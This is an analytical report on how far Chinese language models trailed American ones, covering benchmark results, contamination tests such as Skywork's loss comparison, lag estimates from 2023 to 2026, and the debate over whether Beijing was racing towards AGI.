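Most of the well-known tests were in English, which put Chinese models at a disadvantage. In May 2023, *C-EVAL* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offered a Chinese alternative with 13,948 multiple-choice questions. They cover 52 subjects at four levels, from middle school to professional exams for doctors and tax accountants.

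Huang and colleagues took several precautions against contamination. They avoided the national exams, whose questions are widely available online, and used mock exams and small local ones instead. Most of the questions came from PDF and Word files, which were less likely than ordinary web pages to be in training data. They also kept the answers to 12,342 questions private, so developers had to submit their model's answers to a website, which returned a score.

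C-Eval published results for 11 models at launch. The table shows the three best American models and three Chinese ones. The "hard" questions come from eight subjects in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

| Model | All questions (%) | Hard questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.7 | 54.9 |
| ChatGPT | 54.4 | 41.4 |
| Claude v1.3 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| GLM-130B | 44.0 | 30.7 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 38.9 | 29.2 |
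| MOSS (Fudan University) | 33.1 | 28.4 |

Every question has four options, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, the share it knows is

(score − 25) ÷ 75

which gives 58 per cent for GPT-4 and 25 per cent for GLM-130B. On the hard questions the shares are 40 and 8 per cent. The best Chinese model in the launch results had therefore learned a fair amount about China but could do little university-level science. Baidu's ERNIE Bot was not among the 11 models, so these results do not show how the best Chinese chatbot of the time would have done.

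The ranking changed within six weeks of the launch results. *Leaderboard*, a copy of C-Eval's table with entries up to 19 July 2023, lists ChatGLM2 from Tsinghua and Zhipu first with 71.1 per cent, 2.4 points above GPT-4. That entry dates from 25 June. By 19 July, six Chinese models were ahead of ChatGPT.

ChatGLM2's 2.4-point lead over GPT-4 on C-Eval is unlikely to be luck, because the test has more than 12,000 questions. The lead came from the humanities and social sciences. GPT-4 did better in science and engineering, and led by 54.9 to 50.0 on the hard questions. The C-Eval team ran GPT-4 themselves, whereas Zhipu submitted ChatGLM2's answers. The winning model was evidently not the small ChatGLM2-6B that anyone could download, because that model has its own entry, at 51.7 per cent.

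C-Eval's organisers came to share these doubts. In a disclaimer on the *Leaderboard*, they warn that developers could get good scores by copying answers from GPT-4 or even people, or by finding the test questions and training on them. Keeping the answers private does not prevent any of this. The organisers split the table into models that users could check for themselves and models with limited access.

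### SuperCLUE and preference tests

Multiple-choice exams also leave out most of what people use chatbots for. SuperCLUE, another Chinese benchmark from May 2023, combined multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions that GPT-4 marked, and votes from an online platform where users put a question to two unnamed models and chose the better answer. The SuperCLUE team found that multiple-choice accuracy alone was a poor guide to which open-ended answers people preferred.

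In the United States, Chatbot Arena, a site run by researchers mainly from the University of California, Berkeley, collected similar blind votes. It turned them into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the site's first ranking, also from May 2023, ChatGLM-6B came fifth of nine open models. It was 184 points behind the leader, Vicuna-13B, which would be expected to win about 74 per cent of contests between the two. This was a respectable result for a model with less than half as many parameters as Vicuna, but it was not evidence of how capable China's best models were.

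Blind votes are harder to prepare for than a fixed exam because users keep asking new questions. But voters may prefer a confident answer to a correct one, and the results depend on who votes and which language they use. Chatbot Arena's users wrote mostly in English.

Some rankings resemble preference tests but use no human voters. HKU Business School's *Natural Language Proficiency Ranking (LLM-as-a-judge)* compared 14 models in Chinese, two at a time, on tasks such as answering questions and playing a role. It calculated Elo ratings from the judgements of a specially trained version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Using a model as the judge made thousands of comparisons affordable, but any bias it had towards a certain style would have affected them all.

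### How Skywork tested for contamination

In October 2023 a team at the Chinese internet company Kunlun showed how cheaply a developer could raise its exam scores. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Skywork*, took an early version of their 13-billion-parameter model, which had trained on 500 billion tokens. They then trained it on one billion more, made up of exercises and solutions. This extra 0.2 per cent had a large effect:

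| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| C-Eval score (%) | 28.3 | 50.8 |
| GSM8K score (%) | 6.9 | 40.7 |
| Prediction loss on English web text | 1.86 | 2.09 |
| Prediction loss on Chinese web text | 2.08 | 2.21 |

After training on exam-style questions, a model that had scored little better than guessing came close to ChatGPT's C-Eval score but got worse at predicting ordinary text. A jump of 20 points could therefore come from such training alone, though the result does not show that ChatGLM2 or any other model on the leaderboard was trained this way.

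Wei and colleagues also devised a way to look for such practice in other companies' models. They used GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems in English, which has a published training set and a separate test set. They had GPT-4 write new problems in the same style, then measured each model's prediction loss on all three sets of problems. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A lower loss means the model predicted the text better.

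A model that had seen none of the problems should find all three groups about equally easy. Two differences indicate that it had seen some of them:

- If the loss on the training problems is much lower than on the test problems, the model has probably practised on the training set or something very like it.
- If the loss on the test problems is much lower than on the new problems, the test itself has probably leaked into the training data.

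| Model | Training problems | Test problems | New problems | Test minus training | Test minus new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B (Meta) | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.33 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Baichuan-13B | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.37 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 0.72 | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.37 | −0.03 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| InternLM-20B | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.42 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 0.61 | −0.11 |
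| Aquila2-34B (BAAI) | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.29 | 0.39 | −0.51 |
| Skywork-13B | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Qwen-14B's figures suggest that it was trained heavily on the training set. Its loss of 0.42 on that set means that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 66 per cent, compared with 36 per cent on the test problems. Baichuan's model changed in a similar way between versions, with its GSM8K score rising from 26.6 to 52.8 per cent as its loss on the training problems halved.

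Aquila2-34B is the most serious case. The test problems were far easier for it than new problems of the same kind written by GPT-4, which is hard to explain unless the test was in its training data. Qwen-14B's difference of −0.11 is a much weaker sign. For models with no sign of prior exposure, GPT-4's problems were slightly easier than the test, so a small positive difference is normal and Qwen-14B's result is slightly more than 0.11 below normal.

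Using the GSM8K training set to train models was legitimate, since it was published for that purpose. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 report that it had included part of the set in that model's training data. But comparing two models' scores is unfair if only one was trained on the set. Llama 2 13B scored only 28.7 per cent on GSM8K, and some of Baichuan2's lead over it probably reflects familiarity with this type of question.

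The test can also miss practice, because a model trained on thousands of imitation problems would have similarly low losses on all three groups. Skywork's small differences therefore do not rule out such training. Its losses were all close to 1.0, well below the 1.3 to 1.4 of models that showed no signs of practice, and its developers had trained it on exercises they described as closely related to popular benchmarks.

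The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *InternLM2 Technical Report* repeated the test and reported an unfavorable result for the laboratory's own model. The training problems were easier than the test problems for InternLM2-7B, by 0.34. Its base version showed no such difference, so the model must have been trained on those problems at a later stage. Qwen-7B again had a large difference, 0.55.

The problem also affected models from outside China. *ConStat* (2024) used a different method, comparing a model's score on one benchmark with what its results on similar tests would predict. By this estimate, InternLM2-7B's GSM8K score of 62 per cent was about 19 points too high, and the score of StableLM 2 12B, from the British company Stability AI, was about 18 points too high.

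Models that had trained on test-like material were not necessarily weak. Wei and colleagues tested how well 13 models predicted Chinese web pages published after 1 September 2023, too late for most of the models to have trained on them. Skywork did best and Qwen-14B came second. This method largely avoids contamination, but it favours models trained on plenty of Chinese. It also requires access to a model's probabilities, so the researchers could not use it to compare Qwen with GPT-4.

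### Estimates made in 2023

Few people in 2023 who said how far behind China was also explained how they had measured it.

| When | Who | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Ding and Xiao | "Not far behind" | Model sizes and scores on Western benchmarks, for models released by November 2022 |
| June | Helen Toner, Xiao and Ding | At least two or three years | Conversations with Chinese AI researchers |
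| July | Dong Yuxiao of Tsinghua | A generation | The arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| October | Robin Li of Baidu | No gap | Demonstrations of ERNIE 4.0 |

The April and June estimates come partly from the same people. Ding and Xiao wrote the June article, in *Foreign Affairs*, with Toner, who worked at CSET. They argued that regulation would not make the United States lose its lead, and a large lead supported that argument. But the evidence had also changed since GPT-4 came out, and the views of researchers who build models may be a better guide than the scores in their papers.

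In *ChatGLM*, the slides for a talk on GLM-130B and ChatGLM, Dong (2023) wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed "our" research on large models to be still a generation behind (代差). He may have meant his own laboratory or China as a whole, and he did not say how many years a generation was. The admission is notable because he gave the talk within weeks of ChatGLM2 overtaking GPT-4 on C-Eval. He evidently did not take that result as proof that the gap had closed.

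An estimate of two years or more was reasonable for the models of 2022. GLM-130B, released that August, had only caught up with GPT-3, which dated from May 2020, 26 months earlier. Measured the same way, InternLM lagged by only about six months in the middle of 2023, if its exam scores were a fair guide. Researchers who remembered 2022 and investors who looked at the latest leaderboard could therefore reach very different conclusions.

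### Later reconstructions

Epoch AI has since calculated the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

On this evidence, Chinese laboratories caught up with the models of 2023 sooner than the estimate of "at least two or three years", and Li's claim of equality was wrong. The claim "not far behind" is too vague to test. The index depends on benchmarks, so contamination can distort it, and a single score can hide the fact that a model is strong in mathematics but poor at other work. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 125.8, with an uncertainty range of 118.6 to 130.4.

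Stanford University's annual AI Index gives a different impression because it also counts models. It found 61 notable models from the United States and 15 from China in 2023, and 40 and 15 in 2024. These counts measure how many important models a country produces, not how good its best one is. They also rely on Epoch AI's database and its judgement of what is notable, so they are not independent of Epoch AI's work. A Chinese model that few people abroad had noticed would be less likely to qualify.

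The AI Index's comparison of the best models shows the gap closing quickly. At the end of 2023, the leading American model was 17.5 percentage points ahead of the leading Chinese one on MMLU and 31.6 points ahead on HumanEval, a coding test. A year later the leads were 0.3 and 3.7 points. Part of the narrowing came from real progress, as DeepSeek's V3 showed. But by then leading models were getting nearly 90 per cent of MMLU's questions right, which left little room for one to score much higher than another.

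### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Even with a single index, "months behind" can mean several things. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored 145.1. GPT-5, released that August, scored 150. The five points between them can be turned into time in three ways:

- Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, five points is about four months.
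- OpenAI's o3 had already passed Kimi's score in April 2025, nearly seven months before Kimi came out.
- Moonshot did not pass GPT-5's score until Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, more than eight months after GPT-5 came out.

Estimates of the gap differ because progress comes in jumps, and because some count back to an earlier American model while others count forward to a later Chinese one. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute suggest a much larger gap, with GPT-5 using about 16 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking, though Epoch calls the GPT-5 figure speculative.

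By the backward-looking method, Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind American models. It scored 151.6 in April 2026. The first American model to exceed that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025.

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the gap between open-weight and closed models had averaged four months, or eight index points, since January. The gap had changed little since October 2025, when Epoch AI put it at three months and seven points. Chinese companies make many of the best open models, but the gap does not measure China's position, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is also open and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is closed.

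In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The estimate fits Epoch AI's range, but a model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws may not reflect its ability in other fields.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. The newsletter writer scaling01 reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot had chosen the benchmarks, and in a count of wins, a half-point lead counts as much as a 20-point lead. The independent firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third, behind both American models. That was still a strong result for a Chinese model, although newer American models led the firm's index by the end of September.

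## Whether the Chinese state was racing towards AGI

The size of the gap does not show what the Chinese government was trying to do. China could have trailed by several months because its government was racing and losing, or because its companies were competing while the government had other priorities. In 2023 foreign analysts read the same few official documents and came to opposite conclusions.

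### What the documents promised

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The first of the plan's eight topics for basic research ends with the phrase most important to the later argument, 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. Matthew Johnson translated it for the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025 as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) has "data-driven common AI data models and theories". The translations differ on whether 通用 ("general") describes the intelligence or the models. Johnson's is probably better, since 通用人工智能 is a set term and DigiChina also rendered 数学 ("mathematical") as "data". Even so, the phrase is one research topic among many and has no deadline.

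CSET's July 2023 study gives the plan much more weight, presenting general AI as the plan's key to dominating world AI and gaining a first-mover advantage. In DigiChina's translation, however, the first-mover advantage concerns AI as a whole. CSET's reading has better support in another passage, which calls for research on combining human and machine intelligence, with learning and reflection that "approach or exceed human intelligence levels".

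The next document was the readout of a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 most senior officials, on 28 April 2023. Heide noted that no earlier Politburo readout had promoted general AI. Xinhua's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023) shows that the meeting was about the economy. The readout had one sentence on general AI, in which the Politburo asked officials to value its development, build an ecosystem for innovation and guard against risks. Foreign readers could emphasise either the support for general AI or the risks. South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* began with the leaders' worries.

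A sentence from the Politburo still matters because lower officials treat it as guidance. *Chasing Artificial General Intelligence* (Tao, Han and colleagues, 2025) credits this one with prompting general AI policies in Guangdong and Anhui. The city of Beijing had already promised in February 2023 to help leading local companies match ChatGPT, according to Caixin's *Beijing Government Pledges Support for Homegrown Answer to ChatGPT* (2023).

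Beijing's measures of 23 May 2023 were more practical. According to Heide, the city planned to pool and subsidise computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre, and local teams building large models would probably get priority. The city also intended to use computing power in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. A "data partnership" with nine founding members would supply training text.

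In the English version, the Beijing Municipal Government (2023) calls all this "AGI" and promises to apply AGI technologies to government services, medicine, finance and self-driving cars. Here the term must mostly mean large models and what might soon follow them. Only one of the 21 points is plainly about longer-term work, on new theories of general AI and on agents, robots and brain-inspired systems.

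The table shows what each document committed the authorities to, including the city's wider AI plan, also from May 2023. Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2023) gives that plan in English. The plan's industry target comes from Jin's *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector* (2023).

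| Document | Public money | Computing power | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| National plan, July 2017 | Existing funds and tax breaks; no total | More supercomputing; no capacity given | World's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, with a core AI industry above 1 trillion yuan |
| Politburo readout, April 2023 | None | None | None |
| Beijing's general AI measures, May 2023 | Subsidised computing; no total | Two named public centres; no capacity given | None with a figure |
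| Beijing's AI plan for 2023–2025 | "More financial support"; no total | New or renovated public centres | Core AI industry of 300 billion yuan by 2025 |

None of these targets specifies a level of machine ability. Beijing's industry target required growth of 10 per cent a year, about half the rate that the 2017 plan implied for the whole country. That is surprisingly low for a city trying to build AGI quickly, though a laboratory could make great technical progress without adding much to industrial output.

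### The case that general AI was a state aim

CSET's best evidence is about institutions and predates ChatGPT. Besides backing BIGAI, Beijing's city government announced a General AI Innovation Park near the main universities in November 2021, due for completion in 2024. In October 2022, BIGAI began hosting the country's only National Key Laboratory of General AI. The national science foundation also had funding categories for research combining AI with neuroscience.

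Officials were therefore supporting work on general AI before chatbots became popular, and the Politburo's sentence was not just a reaction to OpenAI. CSET also argued that China was exploring several routes, including brain-computer interfaces. If so, the state could have been interested in AGI even though it had not built a giant language model in 2023.

This is good evidence that parts of the Chinese state wanted general AI, but weaker evidence that the state was racing to build it. A race would require urgency and a large share of the available resources. Governments fund fusion research for decades without making it their first priority, and China has hundreds of laboratories with a national title like BIGAI's.

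CSET wrote that an unrestrained race would be risky, but so would unilateral American limits on AGI or agreements that nobody could verify. It also welcomed contact with Chinese researchers about AI safety.

### The case that China was a follower

Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote about what China could do rather than what its leaders wanted. In June 2023 they argued that Chinese developers were short of advanced chips, worked under censorship and depended heavily on foreign research.

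These constraints can reinforce one another. A follower saves money by copying a proven method, but it has to wait for the leader to publish or at least demonstrate it. If the follower also has few chips, it can run fewer of the failed experiments that lead to new methods. Censorship also takes up engineers' time and makes it riskier to release a model.

Chinese officials acknowledged some of the same weaknesses. The 2017 plan acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Beijing's 2023 documents described the need for computing power as "urgent", which Heide took as a sign that American export controls were hindering the new policy. In April 2025, according to the official Chinese account of a Politburo session, Xi Jinping still spoke of weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies.

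As a forecast, the argument depended on how long the constraints would last, which nobody could know. It also left open whether China was racing, because a country can be behind and still be racing. If it is only months behind, a pause by the leader could let it catch up.

### The case that there was no race

Others thought the Chinese government wanted useful applications and political control, and was not trying to reach AGI. A blunt version of this view circulated in spring 2023 among Westerners who worried about advanced AI and wanted American companies to stop citing China as a reason to hurry. Their argument was partly that China could not buy advanced chips freely or make the best ones itself, but the more distinctive part was political.

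The argument was that the Party puts stability and its own hold on power first, and no developer can guarantee what a large language model will output. A powerful chatbot would eventually produce text on a taboo subject, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The government would then punish the company and block the model, so companies would keep their models weak. Officials would prefer narrow systems for surveillance and censorship, which they could control. Draft rules of April 2023, which banned generated content that subverted state power, seemed to confirm this.

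Critics thought the argument was stated with too much certainty. They said Chinese laboratories' extensive work on large language models was better evidence than a theory about what the Party ought to want. China also had 162 of the world's 500 fastest listed supercomputers, so it could partly compensate for weaker chips by using more of them. Defenders answered that most of those machines predated the export controls. Others noted that Chinese companies could rent chips abroad, and that a chip shortage that worsened over many years would matter little if AGI came soon.

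Even if China was not racing towards AGI in 2023, that did not show that it would hold back if American companies stopped. A government with little interest in AGI while it is behind might become very interested once it had a chance to lead. Its interest might also fall, because it would have less reason to fear falling behind a rival that had slowed down.

The documents of 2023 fit well with the view that senior officials saw AI as one important technology among several and did not expect human-level systems soon. If that view is right, the state was not racing towards AGI, even if the prediction that Beijing would ban strong models was wrong.

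### What the analysts were really disagreeing about

Much of the dispute arises because "general AI" can mean either versatile systems or human-level ones. By May 2023 the Chinese state was plainly promoting versatile systems, but the official documents contain very little about human-level ones. CSET's study did not separate the two, so evidence that the state sought versatile systems also counts towards the claim that it sought human-level ones.

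Analysts also differed over whose aims count as the state's. BIGAI's goal arguably does, because public bodies founded and funded the institute. DeepSeek's goal was Liang Wenfeng's own, and he funded it with a hedge fund's money. Johnson did not keep company and state views separate when he cited Alibaba's chief executive, who had called AGI a certainty, as evidence that "the Party-state" thought general intelligence attainable. The remark is better evidence of Alibaba's view than of the state's. Similarly, Sam Altman's hopes for AGI are not US government policy, although the Party has more power over Chinese companies than Washington has over OpenAI.

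Government spending is harder to fake than an aim stated in a speech, but its purpose is less clear because computing centres and chip factories have many uses. Tao and colleagues report that by mid-2024 the government had spent 43.5 billion yuan on a national computing network that it launched in 2021. ByteDance reportedly set aside 40 billion yuan for AI chips in 2025 alone, nearly as much as the government had spent on its main computing project in more than three years.

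The network's design suggests that the government was not rushing to train the most capable model. The government spread the network across eight regional hubs, partly to use cheap land and renewable energy in the west, and many of the western centres ended up mostly storing data. A government in a hurry would probably have put its best chips in a few places and given them to its best laboratories.

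The state spent more than the 43.5 billion yuan. China Mobile, a state-owned company, invested 21.6 billion yuan in two centres with 9,200 servers built on Huawei's Ascend chips. The third national chip fund was larger than the first two combined. These investments could support a later push for AGI, but they would also make sense if the government only wanted to stop relying on American technology.

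### DeepSeek and the policies of 2025

DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 counted against parts of all three readings. It showed that a Chinese company could be only a few months behind OpenAI's o1 despite the constraints Toner, Xiao and Ding described. The prediction that Chinese models would either stay weak or lead to a crackdown also proved wrong. Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day DeepSeek released R1, and officials had evidently come to accept imperfect control over what chatbots say. But R1 was poor evidence for a state programme, since the government's attention came after a private company had succeeded.

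On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xi called for breakthroughs in theory, chips and basic software, and for using China's system of mobilising resources nationwide. This is the best evidence since 2023 that China's top leaders were racing to advance AI. But Xi also wanted to "prioritize application-oriented development", according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025).

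The Politburo met about the economy on the same day and, according to Xinhua, called for speeding up "AI Plus", a policy of using AI throughout the economy. At the equivalent meeting two years earlier, it had called for general AI.

The State Council set out the AI Plus policy in August 2025. Its targets are for use:

- By 2027, more than 70 per cent adoption of new intelligent devices and AI agents, and close integration of AI with six priority areas.
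- By 2030, more than 90 per cent adoption.
- By 2035, a new stage of an "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

The 90 per cent target measures how widely AI is used, not progress towards AGI. China could meet it with systems no more capable than those of 2025, if they were cheap and people found them useful. It could also miss the target badly even if one laboratory built a human-level system.

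Johnson nevertheless argued that AGI had become central to Beijing's strategy. His best point is that applications and frontier research support each other. Widespread use brings revenue, data and political support, while better models make more uses possible. An emphasis on applications therefore doesn't prove that leaders are indifferent to AGI, and Xi did ask for both.

Other parts of Johnson's case stretch the term. In June 2025 the industry ministry called for planning "general large models" (通用大模型) alongside models for particular industries. Here "general" only means that a model is not specialised, but Johnson took this as a sign that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. He also cited the 2017 plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". In machine learning, generalisation means doing well on examples outside the training data, and even a system that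 only recognises faces needs it. Johnson's local examples are stronger, especially Shanghai's programme of April 2025, which divided general AI into fields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

*Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), by Sinolytics, a consultancy that advises Western companies on China, used some of the same evidence but reached a different conclusion. It found that China had "not officially designated AGI as a national goal", although interest had grown since 2017. Sinolytics finished its research in March 2025, before the study session and the AI Plus targets, but neither set a formal AGI goal.

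The Party's October 2025 recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan continued in the same direction and called for China to carry out AI Plus in full and take the lead in industrial uses of AI. They also promised "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in key technologies, including chips. They listed robots and brain-computer interfaces among the industries of the future, which fits CSET's view that China was keeping several routes open. The recommendations did not name general AI as a goal.

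On this evidence, Sinolytics was right about the formal goal. Johnson was right that China's leaders wanted advanced models as well as widespread use, but he did not show that AGI, in the sense of human-level AI, was a "top-priority project". To show that, he would have needed something like a deadline for reaching a certain level of ability, a dedicated budget, or an order giving a few laboratories priority access to the country's chips.

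### The proposal for an American Manhattan Project

These questions mattered in Washington because the belief that China was racing towards AGI could justify the United States doing the same. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made funding a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI the first of its annual recommendations. Under the proposal, the government would offer multi-year contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department would give their supplies its highest priority rating. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

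The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Beijing's officials must have meant something far less capable when they promised to apply "AGI technologies" to public services. An American who applied the commission's definition to the city's English text would badly misunderstand it.

Supporters of the proposal had a serious argument about timing. Data centres and power stations take years to build, so a government that waited for proof of a Chinese programme might start too late. CSET had also warned that restraint by one side alone could be dangerous. These are reasons to take precautions in case there is a race, but some precautions cost less, such as the closer monitoring of Chinese research that CSET recommended.

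The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission's report offered no real evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. Max Tegmark, who had spoken at BAAI's conference the year before, called an AGI race a "suicide race" because nobody knew how to control AGI. He thought it made little difference which country was ahead.

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected on strategic grounds to a Manhattan Project for AGI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The original Manhattan Project was secret, but China would almost certainly notice an enormous programme to build AGI. It might see the programme as a bid for permanent dominance and respond with sabotage or a crash programme of its own. The proposal could therefore start the race that it assumed was already under way. This objection is strongest if China was not already racing, so the value of an American programme depended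 partly on a question that the commission had treated as settled.

The Trump administration later made the same comparison in its November 2025 order for the Genesis Mission, which it likened to the Manhattan Project in urgency, but the mission was meant to speed up scientific research with AI, not to build AGI. The Manhattan Project is also a warning about mistaken beliefs. Its scientists had feared a German bomb, and the project continued even after Allied investigators had found, by late 1944, that Germany was nowhere near having one.
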